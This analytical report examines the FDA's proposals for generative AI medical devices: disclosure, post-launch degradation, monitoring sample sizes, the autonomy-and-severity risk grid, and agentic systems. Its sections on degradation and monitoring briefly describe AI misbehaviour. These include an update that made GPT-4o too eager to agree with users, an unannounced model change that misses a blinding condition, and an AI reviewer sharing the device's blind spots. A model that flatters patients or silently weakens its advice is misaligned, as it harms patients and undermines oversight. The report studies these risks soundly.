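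Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, thinks disclosure could become a selling point. It argued in 2024 that developers who publish summaries of their training data make their customers' devices easier to clear. The incentive to disclose would be strongest if the FDA asked for less testing when a model was well documented. If good documentation cut the extra test cases a sponsor needed from 6,000 to 750, for example, sponsors would look for well-documented models, and developers would have a commercial reason to provide them. But the discussion paper sets no expectations for evidence, so developers cannot yet estimate what good documentation would be worth.

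Voluntary filing could also skew the files the FDA receives toward better-performing models, because a developer whose model performs well across patient groups has more reason to file than one that has found a serious weakness. Reviewers could not safely treat a missing file as a bad sign, though, because the developer might have decided the paperwork was not worth the effort.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include foundation model providers, drew on feedback from those providers, device makers and health systems for its comments to the FDA. The Chamber wants evaluation standards to be developed with industry and standards bodies, "not by FDA alone". This position concerns testing and represents the whole coalition, so it is weak evidence of what any foundation model developer would agree to disclose.

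In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them. But when a device uses another company's model, the sponsor knows the device and its intended patients, while the model's developer knows the training data and its own test results. The master file would leave the sponsor responsible for the device, and Katten reports that the FDA is inviting comment on how its expectations should apply when the sponsor does not control the model.

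In the meantime, sponsors have to get what information they can through their contracts. Hall Render advises companies to review their terms on transparency, audit rights, versions, update notices and incident response, and to plan for losing the service. A large device maker may be able to negotiate all of these terms, but a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars a month on a model will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract or choose another model.

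## Performance that degrades after testing

The fourth risk the FDA names, in Eglovitch's account, is that the device or its components may perform worse across test environments and in real-world use. This wording covers three problems. A device may do worse in the clinic than in testing from the first day of use. It may get worse over several years while its software stays the same, because patients or medical practice change. It may also get worse because somebody changes the device itself.

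The bleed detector could lose accuracy on its first day at a hospital whose scanners produce noisier images than those in the test. It could lose more a few years later, when the hospital replaces the scanners. Even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its flags can be less reliable where bleeding is less common than in the test. In the example test, 40% of the scans showed bleeding and 86% of the flags were right. At a hospital where only 50 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, the detector would flag 46 of those and 95 of the other 950, so only 46 of its 141 flags (33%) would be right.

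### A sepsis alarm before and during the pandemic

Many US hospitals have used a program from the records company Epic that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA had not authorized it, but it made the same kind of bounded prediction as the earlier AI devices. Epic had reported that the program gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found a rate of 63% at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

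That gap already existed before COVID-19 changed who was in the hospital. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Michigan hospital switched the program off in April 2020 because the new mix of patients was setting off spurious alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at 24 hospitals and found that the daily total rose 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic while the number of inpatients fell 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since COVID-19 patients were very ill. The program's behavior changed sharply without any change to its software, but the count doesn't measure how much accuracy the program lost.

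On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including generative ones, Crowell & Moring reported. According to Medical Device Network (2025), the agency reasoned that companies test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave as its surroundings change. The FDA asked about performance metrics, the balance between human and automated review, and the use of health records, device logs and patient feedback, according to Katten.

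### More parts, and more people who can change them

An earlier device normally changes only when its maker releases a new version. The sponsor of the headache program could reword the prompt, add a new guideline to the documents the program searches, tighten a filter, or let patients speak instead of typing. Any of these changes might look like routine maintenance but still alter the advice. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, one change to the workflow increased major hallucinations about sixfold. Voice input would add errors in recognizing speech, even if nothing else changed.

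The model itself can also change after testing. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FDA distinguishes three kinds of change: updates and retraining by the sponsor, ongoing evolution of the model, and updates by a third-party developer. A model that keeps learning from use would be the hardest to test, because it would soon differ from the version tested. But the FDA had not approved any such device as of November 2024, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health. Updates by third-party developers are the more immediate concern, because developers routinely update general-purpose models.

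Suppose the headache program requests its rented model by a general name that always points to the newest version. The model's developer hears complaints about needless warnings from users of its general chatbot. Without announcing the change, it replaces the model with one it has trained to give shorter and less alarming answers.

The next morning, a 68-year-old woman tells the program she has had a new headache for two weeks, her scalp hurts when she combs her hair, and her jaw gets tired when she chews. These are classic signs of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness within days if untreated. The old model would have asked about her vision and told her to seek care that day. The new one doesn't ask about her vision. It suggests the cause may be muscle tension, mentions perhaps seeing a dentist, and tells her to make a routine appointment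 if the headache continues.

The answer passes the sponsor's filter because it is polite and within the program's purpose. The prompt, the guideline documents, and the model's name in the log are the same as the day before. The sponsor could learn of the change by rerunning its tests, from a clinician who happened to read the conversation, or from the woman's complaint after she lost her sight.

A sponsor can avoid unexpected updates by using a fixed, dated version of the model, if the developer offers one. This only postpones the problem, because developers eventually retire old models and the sponsor must then move to a new one on the developer's schedule. Covington reports that the FDA wants to know which contractual and technical controls would let a sponsor detect and respond to updates.

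### How much behavior changes between versions

Newer models can give fewer medical disclaimers even as their medical knowledge improves. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) compared language models from different years on the same medical questions. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 models to 0.97% in 2025 models. Although a disclaimer does not make bad advice safe, a sponsor that had relied on the model to add one would have lost it by upgrading.

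Over roughly the same period, models' health answers improved steeply. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses criteria written by physicians to grade answers in 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%, and its o3 model scored 60% the following spring. OpenAI was grading its own products, but a gain this large suggests that a sponsor that froze its model in 2024 to keep its test results valid would have denied patients a much better one.

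Developers' own tests can miss a harmful change. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made the model too eager to agree with users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. If a patient insisted that her headache was only stress, such a model could have agreed when it should have asked about her vision.

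The best-known measurement comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell by about four percentage points. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the results on primes showed a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability, since neither version seemed able to do the task and the newer one just guessed differently. This is a fair criticism of the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it would not reassure a sponsor, because a change in behavior can affect patients even if the model's underlying ability stays the same.

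A gap of four points could also be partly chance. In *Verifiable by Construction*, GPT-5.4 mini's score varied by more than eight points between runs without any update. A sponsor therefore needs to run both the old and new versions several times before blaming an update for a lower score. None of these four comparisons tested a finished device with its own prompt and filters, which might reduce or amplify the effect of a change in the model.

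### Three ways to monitor a device on sale

The discussion paper describes three monitoring methods, which suit different kinds of degradation.

| Method | What the sponsor compares | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat benchmarking | Answers to the same test before and after | A changed model, prompt or filter | Changes in patients, and failures outside the test |
| Clinician review of samples | Errors in real conversations from two periods | Any error the reviewers recognize, whatever its cause | Rare errors |
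| Drift detection | Patterns in inputs and outputs over time | Sudden shifts, often within days | Errors that leave the overall pattern intact |

Repeat benchmarking takes little work once the sponsor has automated the grading. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that sponsors rerun a test every night, so that they would detect an unannounced update by morning. The test would catch the new model's failure with arteritis only if it contained enough arteritis cases. Its score would also stay just as good if the program's patients became older or sicker, because the test cases would not change.

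Clinicians who read real conversations can find problems that no test writer thought of, but they need to read a great many. Suppose the headache program gives bad advice in 1% of conversations, and the sponsor wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of conversations to review in each period is

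n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The reviewers would expect about 23 errors in the first period and 46 in the second. At five minutes per conversation, reviewing each period's sample would take about 190 hours, more than a month's work for one full-time clinician. If the program holds 100,000 conversations a month and its error rate doubles, 1,000 more patients would get bad advice in the month it takes to collect the second sample.

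The estimate assumes that reviewers recognize every error. If they catch only half, the rate they observe rises from 0.5% to 1%, and detecting that takes about 4,700 conversations per period. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 even with perfect reviewers. If one patient in 2,000 has arteritis, a random sample of 2,300 conversations would include about one such patient, so the sponsor would probably never notice the failure by random sampling. It could do better by choosing conversations that mention a sore scalp or a tired jaw, but it would have to suspect the problem first.

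The sponsor can detect drift without anyone knowing the right answers, for example by tracking how often the program tells patients to seek care the same day. If that rate fell from 12% to 9% over 10,000 conversations in the week after the update, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop. But the cause might be harmless, such as the end of a flu season that had brought in sicker patients.

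Imaging research shows the same ambiguity. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested three detection methods on chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared, and found that a model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed. A drift alarm therefore does not show that patients are receiving worse advice, and is best used as a reason to review conversations.

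The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, according to Innolitics. An AI reviewer could read all 100,000 conversations, which would remove the sampling problem for any error it recognizes. But if it runs on the same foundation model as the device, it may overlook the same signs of arteritis that the device misses. An update to the reviewer's model could also change its grading, and the sponsor might then see fewer reported errors even though the device's error rate had not fallen.

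### Change plans written in advance

A predetermined change control plan works well when the sponsor knows what it will change. The bleed detector's maker could plan to retrain the network each year on new scans and release the updated version only if sensitivity stayed at least 92% and specificity at least 90% on a fixed test. The FDA could assess the whole plan beforehand because the task and the possible outputs would remain the same. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* notes that earlier draft guidance called for such protocols to set the metrics, the statistical analysis and the targets that a revised algorithm must reach.

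The headache program's sponsor can plan some changes in the same way, such as adding Spanish. But it cannot describe next year's foundation model, because another company will build that model and may not have decided how. At most, the sponsor could write that it will adopt any successor that passes the tests the device passed before. That plan would specify the tests but not the change, and the tests would cover only failures that somebody expected. A successor might pass every headache case and still be more likely to recommend drug doses, or to change its answer when an anxious patient pushes back.

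A plan also assumes that the sponsor tests a change before releasing it. If the developer updates the model without notice, patients are already using the new version when the sponsor first tests it. A plan for developer updates can work only if the sponsor controls when the new version reaches patients.

Innolitics is more optimistic and has compared a PCCP to the common programming practice of writing tests before code, except that the FDA approves the tests. The discussion paper gives this view some support, since it raises the possibility of re-benchmarking a modified device "against the same capabilities" and mentions a PCCP as one mechanism. CTA, the consumer electronics trade association, praised the FDA for applying PCCPs to predictive AI but urged the agency to understand the gaps specific to generative AI before drafting new plans for that technology.

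UpDoc's clearance suggests a workable compromise, since it allows planned changes only if the insulin dosing rules stay the same. A device whose generative model makes the medical judgment has no equivalent fixed rules.

Some changes may need neither a plan nor a new submission. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering a range of controls, from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to authorization before the change takes effect. Assigning changes to these levels will be hard because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect; for example, a one-sentence change to a prompt can alter more answers than a redesigned screen.

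### Less evidence before launch, more afterwards

The paper asks whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the sponsor monitors it more closely after launch. Innolitics, whose clients would gain from a faster route to market, argues that it should, because a premarket study measures one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the device and the versions they receive, and it spreads the cost over the years in which the product earns money.

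Much of this is right, and the FDA's view of static tests in 2025 supports it. No premarket study, however large, could have caught the update that changed the advice on arteritis. This shows that a changing device needs monitoring, but not that monitoring can replace premarket evidence. A larger study before launch could still find faults in the first version, and the sponsor could fix them before any patient was harmed.

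Monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, and judging by the numbers above, it may not find a rare one at all. The exchange is therefore most reasonable for mistakes that are common, quickly noticed and easy to reverse. Some of the uncertainty can also be reduced before launch without exposing patients. For example, a program that summarizes records could run in the clinic with its outputs hidden from staff, in what is called a shadow deployment, which would reveal a drop in performance after testing.

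The exchange also depends on whether the FDA can enforce monitoring after launch. Lenz points out that under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without a design change. She thinks the paper's postmarket ideas may require new legal authority. According to RAPS, a group commenting on earlier draft guidance for AI devices complained that the draft "encourages, but does not require" monitoring after launch. If a sponsor could launch with less evidence and later cut back its monitoring without penalty, patients would face more uncertainty and get little in return.

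The earlier FDA guidance that Lenz describes allowed flexibility when questions remained about a device's effectiveness. The new question is about the overall balance of benefit and risk, so it could also cover doubts about safety, which are harder to leave until later.

### Who would monitor, and who would pay

MedTech Dive reports that the paper would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, healthcare institutions, payers and others. The more than 100 responses to the 2025 request suggest that those roles could be contentious. Patients wanted stronger reporting after launch, medical groups said that manufacturers should do that reporting, and device companies asked the FDA to use its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes industry associations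 taking the same position as the device companies.

In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association accepts that bias, hallucinations and model drift call for evaluation after deployment, and it sees gaps in the current framework. But it asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the shortage of money and infrastructure, particularly at rural and safety-net hospitals, as 24x7 reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants postmarket controls to increase with a device's risk.

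A clinic whose patients have 200 conversations a month with the headache program would need almost a year to collect 2,300, and another year to collect as many for comparison. Detecting the rise in time to act on it therefore requires combining data from many sites. Usually only the sponsor can do that, which supports the hospitals on this point.

The required sample size hardly depends on how many customers the sponsor has. A company with a million conversations a month would review about 0.2% of them, while a start-up with 5,000 would review nearly half. Innolitics expects the exchange to help companies that cannot afford large premarket studies, but those companies could struggle to pay for the monitoring.

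The sponsor can't do all the monitoring alone, because it has the transcripts but often doesn't learn the outcomes. If the woman with arteritis loses her sight, an eye clinic will probably record the diagnosis, but its staff may not know that she had asked a program for advice. The FDA's outside advisers discussed this kind of problem in November 2024. Their chairperson, Ami Bhatt, said that the agency had built surveillance for drugs and devices before but that "generative AI is different". According to RAPS, the committee's ideas included periodic reviews of transcripts, reports of errors to manufacturers, and a central database. A shared database could connect the clinic's diagnosis with the sponsor's transcript, but somebody would have to fund it, and clinics would have to ask patients whether they had consulted a program.

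## Independence of action and severity of harm

Hospitals and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce want the FDA to reserve its strictest monitoring for the riskiest devices, so the agency needs a way to rank them by risk, and the discussion paper suggests a grid. According to Eglovitch, the horizontal axis runs from functions that only inform to functions that act entirely on their own, and the vertical axis from limited to severe consequences if somebody relies on a wrong output. Risk rises from the lower left to the upper right.

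### Four levels of activity

Crowell & Moring list the four levels. At the first, the device gives non-directive information, such as a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke, and leaves the decision open. At the second, it gives action-directing information that steers the user toward a particular step, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. At the third, it takes the action under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts with full autonomy. Taking action includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug, and starting a set of hospital orders.

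Innolitics and Crowell & Moring report how the FDA's examples compare with each other. The table's last column adds what could go wrong.

| Example | Activity | Consequences | Possible harm from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Directs an action | Limited | The rash itches for longer |
| Whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs an action | Severe | A heart attack goes untreated |
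| How to adjust basal (long-acting) insulin | Directs an action | Severe | Blood sugar falls low enough to cause a coma |
| Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Takes an action | Lower than for stroke treatment | Side effects or an allergic reaction |
| Clot-dissolving treatment for stroke | Takes an action | Severe | Fatal bleeding in the brain |

The last two examples have different consequences even if the software acts with the same independence in both. In the strep case, a test has already confirmed the infection, and the main danger of the usual antibiotics is an allergic reaction. Clot-dissolving drugs can save a patient whose stroke comes from a blocked artery but kill one whose stroke comes from a bleed.

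Giving information can also be riskier than taking action. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man his chest pain is heartburn, he could die at home because he believed it. Software that prescribes penicillin for a confirmed infection acts more independently and would usually put the patient in less danger.

### When information becomes direction

The boundary between informing and directing is gradual. For example, a program could give any of these answers to a 60-year-old man who reports a tight chest and sweating:

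1. Chest pain has many causes, from heartburn to heart attacks.
2. Tightness with sweating can be a sign of a heart attack.
3. At 60, with your symptoms, a heart attack is a real possibility, and early treatment saves lives.
4. Call 911 now.

Only the last answer is an instruction, but many people would call an ambulance after reading the third. Hall Render reports that the FDA thinks an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should".

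For the same reason, the FDA doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes an answer less directive. In the earlier example, the headache program told a woman to take 600 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. She may have the tablets at home while her doctor's office is closed until Monday, so even with the disclaimer, she could take that dose tonight. A reply that referred her to a pharmacist without naming a dose would be less directive.

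A single answer can also recommend several different actions. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), who tested chatbots' advice on seeking care in *CARE-Bench*, told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The chatbot advised lying down and sipping water, listed about a dozen signs that would justify calling 911, and then asked which symptoms the user had. Hua and colleagues argue that it should have asked its questions first, with only brief safety advice.

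They also checked whether people agree on what such answers tell a patient to do. Software sorted each reply into one of four actions: asking for more information, self-care, routine care or urgent care. In a sample of 120 replies, one human reviewer agreed with the software on 95% and another on 85%. That is fairly good agreement, but FDA reviewers would have a harder task because they would also have to judge how strongly an answer directs the patient.

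### Users who cannot check the answer

The FDA is considering whether a function is riskier if its users are less able to recognize a mistake. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the agency is concerned about this with patients, who may lack the medical knowledge to evaluate an output. For example, a patient taking lisinopril may see no reason to question a recommendation of high-dose ibuprofen, though a nurse might object to it.

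The agency raises a similar concern about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field. A dermatologist can check a program's opinion of a mole against her own, but a family doctor may have asked the program because he was unsure. He may also benefit most from it if the nearest dermatologist has a three-month waiting list.

Medical training does not eliminate false reliance on a model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, an August 2026 study, tested 46 licensed physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. Each completed 16 cases, and the invitation did not mention that the model's answer or citations would be wrong in some of them. As the title indicates, the model made the physicians more accurate overall but led some to rely on it when it was wrong.

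If a program reports a blood sodium level of 128 when the true value is 138, even a specialist can't see the mistake by looking at the patient. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is considering a higher rating on the consequences axis for measurements, laboratory tests and signal processing. These functions don't direct anyone to act, but a number can still determine treatment if doctors treat every patient below a certain threshold.

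### Laypeople with and without a chatbot

The best trial evidence on patients as users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service site.

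The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

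Much of the loss came before the model gave its advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

Participants then did only slightly better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions on participants' final lists were correct. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised by the model to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

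The FDA's concern that patients may not recognize a wrong answer therefore covers only part of the problem. Patients can also cause wrong answers by leaving out facts whose importance they don't understand. A clinician using the same program usually knows which facts to supply.

The trial is a limited guide to future devices because its models date from 2024 and its participants were imagining an illness, so they couldn't notice a symptom the text left out. It also doesn't show that chatbots led people to worse choices of care, since the control group did no better. But it is strong evidence that a model's own score is a poor guide to how well patients will do with it. Testing with simulated patients did not solve this problem, as they chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted those of real people. A sponsor that tested the headache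 program only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate its benefit.

Newer models still often fail to ask for missing facts. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on cases where the right response was to ask for more information. The models asked 19% of the time without special instructions and 33.5% of the time when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) compared 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model was 74% accurate, and newer models were not better overall.

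These studies tested general chatbots, which are outside the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. A sponsor could design a device to interview patients more thoroughly, as a nurse does on a telephone advice line. But many people already use general chatbots this way. A 2026 poll cited by Hua and colleagues found that 32% of US adults had used one for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

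### Sending too few or too many people to hospital

A program that advises people whether to seek care can recommend too little care or too much. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for consumers, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. For clear emergencies, 33 of 64 answers (51.6%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. For cases that patients could safely monitor at home, 83 of 128 answers (64.8%) recommended more care than necessary, although none recommended an emergency department.

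The emergency figure needs caution because it rests on four cases covering only two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors involved the same asthma attack. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the four cases to six other models. With the original instructions, which forced the models to choose a letter from A to D, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. But all the answers in that 50% advised care on the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24–48 hours". The true error rate is therefore uncertain, though same-day care could still be too late for someone struggling to breathe.

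*CARE-Bench* shows that models can differ widely in how often they miss urgent cases and how often they recommend urgent care unnecessarily. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent cases and wrongly recommended it in 16.5% of the others. For Gemini Pro, the rates were 37.3% and 6.0%. The contrast between the models is more reliable than the exact figures, because there were only 51 urgent cases and GPT-5.5 also helped write the test and classified the answers.

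Suppose two versions of the headache program made errors at these rates. If 10,000 people used each version and 200 of them needed emergency care, the results would be:

| | Cautious version | Reserved version |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 180 | 125 |
| Emergencies missed | 20 | 75 |
| Other people sent to hospital | 1,617 | 588 |

The cautious version catches 55 more emergencies and sends 1,029 more people to hospital unnecessarily, or about 19 for each extra emergency. Many doctors would accept that ratio for a brain hemorrhage. If only 20 of the 10,000 needed emergency care, the cautious version would send about 190 people unnecessarily for each extra emergency it caught, and the reserved version might be the better choice.

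Unnecessary visits waste money and can delay treatment for everyone, because the 1,617 people crowd the same emergency departments as the 180. Hall Render reports that the FDA also mentions anxiety and a loss of trust over time. If repeated false alarms reduced the share of people who follow the cautious version's advice from 90% to 60%, while 90% still followed the reserved version's, 108 of the cautious version's 180 correctly identified emergencies would reach hospital, compared with 113 of the reserved version's 125. The cautious version would get fewer emergencies treated despite detecting more. Nobody knows whether trust would fall that far, but a test that counted only missed emergencies could not detect this harm. Innolitics reports that the FDA would count both missed emergencies and false alarms.

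### Probability and severity

Device makers already assess risk with ISO 14971, an international standard that combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lenz thinks the FDA's grid mirrors this approach. A more independent device gets less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. The grid's other axis, consequences, corresponds to severity.

The probability of harm depends on a program's error rate as well as its independence. Suppose an autonomous program makes a wrong decision in 0.1% of cases and carries out every decision. It would put one patient in 1,000 at risk. An advice program that is wrong in 5% of cases, and whose users follow half of its wrong answers, would put 25 in 1,000 at risk. If the possible harm is equally severe, the autonomous program is safer, although it ranks higher on the grid. The grid is therefore more useful for deciding how much evidence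 to require for a device whose error rate is unknown than for estimating the risk of a tested device.

The proposals for patients and measurements also fit the two axes poorly. Suppose a program recommends 100 dangerous insulin doses. If nurses check the doses and notice 80 of them, 20 reach a patient. If patients have to check for themselves and notice only 10, the number rises to 90. Each dose does the same damage in both cases, so under the ISO method only the probability of harm differs. But according to Innolitics, the FDA might move patient-facing functions up the consequences axis. A sponsor would then have to record the same fact as probability in its ISO risk file and as severity on the FDA's grid.

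### What a position on the grid would decide

The grid leaves open the three questions Covington raised: whether a function is a device, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, and which device class each region would correspond to.

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA sees its concern about users' knowledge as consistent with the clinical decision support exclusion's requirement for independent review. The two don't match exactly, because the exclusion covers only software for health professionals. A program that advises patients cannot qualify, however mild its advice.

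A tool for clinicians could rank fairly high on the grid and still go unreviewed. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that in January the FDA eased enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. A single recommendation is generally more directive than a list of options.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before placing it on the grid. In its letter of 19 October, the Chamber supports the two-axis structure and agrees with the FDA about disclaimers, but argues that companies and reviewers have no consistent basis for using the structure. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples from different medical fields. These criteria should cover the harms of sending too many people for care as well as too few.

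The Chamber's strongest point is that if the evidence required rose sharply at the boundary between informing and directing, companies might design products to avoid crossing it. Suppose a non-directive program needed 300 test cases, while an action-directing one needed 3,000 and a clinical trial. The headache program's sponsor could save a lot of money by replacing "Call 911 now" with "These symptoms can be a sign of a stroke", and patients would get a less useful warning. The Chamber therefore wants requirements to increase gradually with risk. The FDA's proposal to judge outputs by their substance would also make such rewording less profitable.

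The Chamber is less convincing on patients. It does not want the FDA to presume that a function is riskier because patients use it, and it contrasts a tool that prepares information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. These tools do carry different risks, and the presence of a qualified reviewer should count. But Bean and colleagues found that people using the models did much worse than the models alone, so a sponsor should have to test its device with real patients before claiming that its safeguards work. That would address the risk directly, without presuming that every patient-facing function is riskier.

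The Chamber also warns against letting the grid become a new classification system. Under current law, a function's position on the grid does not determine its class or whether it has a predicate. Advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high on the consequences axis, but UpDoc had a predicate and reached the market through 510(k). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes 510(k) as the pathway for moderate-risk devices. A program that generated the doses itself, instead of applying fixed rules as UpDoc does, could have the same position on the grid but need a different route to market.

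## Systems that carry out several steps on their own

The FDA's grid is easiest to apply to a function that produces one output. Agentic systems are harder to place because they plan and carry out several steps, and may act on the output of each step before anyone has seen it.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses pneumonia to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A doctor can ask a chatbot which antibiotics hospitals usually give, and it replies with text. She could instead tell an agent to prepare one patient's treatment, and it would calculate his risk scores, look up his allergies and earlier lab cultures, check for drug interactions, and queue the antibiotic orders for her to sign.

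Some earlier devices also act without a clinician. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018, examines photographs of a diabetic patient's retinas and reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret the images. The controller in an automated insulin pump typically reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the flow of insulin every five minutes, or 288 times a day. But its decisions are all of the same kind, and the next reading helps show whether the last adjustment was too large. An agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far, so testers cannot list every possible sequence of steps in advance. The agent may also get no signal that an early step was wrong.

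### How an early error travels

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA asks whether three features of agents call for extra evaluation or oversight: autonomous action over several steps, the use of external tools, and fewer opportunities for human review. All three matter in one task that Jiang and colleagues set, in which the agent must find a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below 3.5, order 10 milliequivalents of potassium for every 0.1 of shortfall.

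Suppose a woman with weak kidneys had a level of 2.9 on Monday. Her doctor treated her, and by Thursday the level was a normal 4.4. The agent should find Thursday's result and order nothing, but it uses Monday's result because the search tool lists the oldest results first.

| Step | What the agent does | Would a check of this step alone find the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Takes 2.9 as the current level | Only if the check compares dates |
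| Calculate the dose | (3.5 − 2.9) / 0.1 × 10 = 60 units | No, the arithmetic is right |
| Place the order | Orders 60 units of oral potassium for the right patient | No, the order matches the calculation |
| Message the patient | Tells her that her potassium is low and her medicine is ready | No, the message matches the order |

Weak kidneys remove potassium slowly, so the extra dose could disturb the patient's heart rhythm. The last three steps follow correctly from the first, and they make the mistake look more credible. If a chatbot had told a nurse that the level was 2.9, the nurse might have remembered the newer result before ordering anything. The agent creates the order before anyone sees the number.

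The tools also depend on people whom the sponsor does not control. Jiang and colleagues separate the clinician's instruction from the "context" that a hospital's administrators maintain, such as test codes and dosing rules, because many hospitals configure their record systems differently. An agent that works in one hospital could therefore fail in another because of a wrong code. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a test of how well agents answer questions from patient records, includes questions for which the record contains no relevant result, as well as case-sensitive terms. An agent that searches for "glu" when the system uses "GLU" might get an empty list and report that the patient never had a glucose test.

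### How errors add up

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 98% each, this is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67, or 67%

One task in three would contain at least one error, even though each step looks reliable on its own. Checks after each step improve the result considerably if they catch errors and the agent then fixes them.

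| Share of errors caught and fixed | Success per step | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 67% |
| Half | 99% | 82% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 97.5% | 99.95% | 99% |

Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly stops 1% of correct steps, it will interrupt about 18% of 20-step tasks for no reason.

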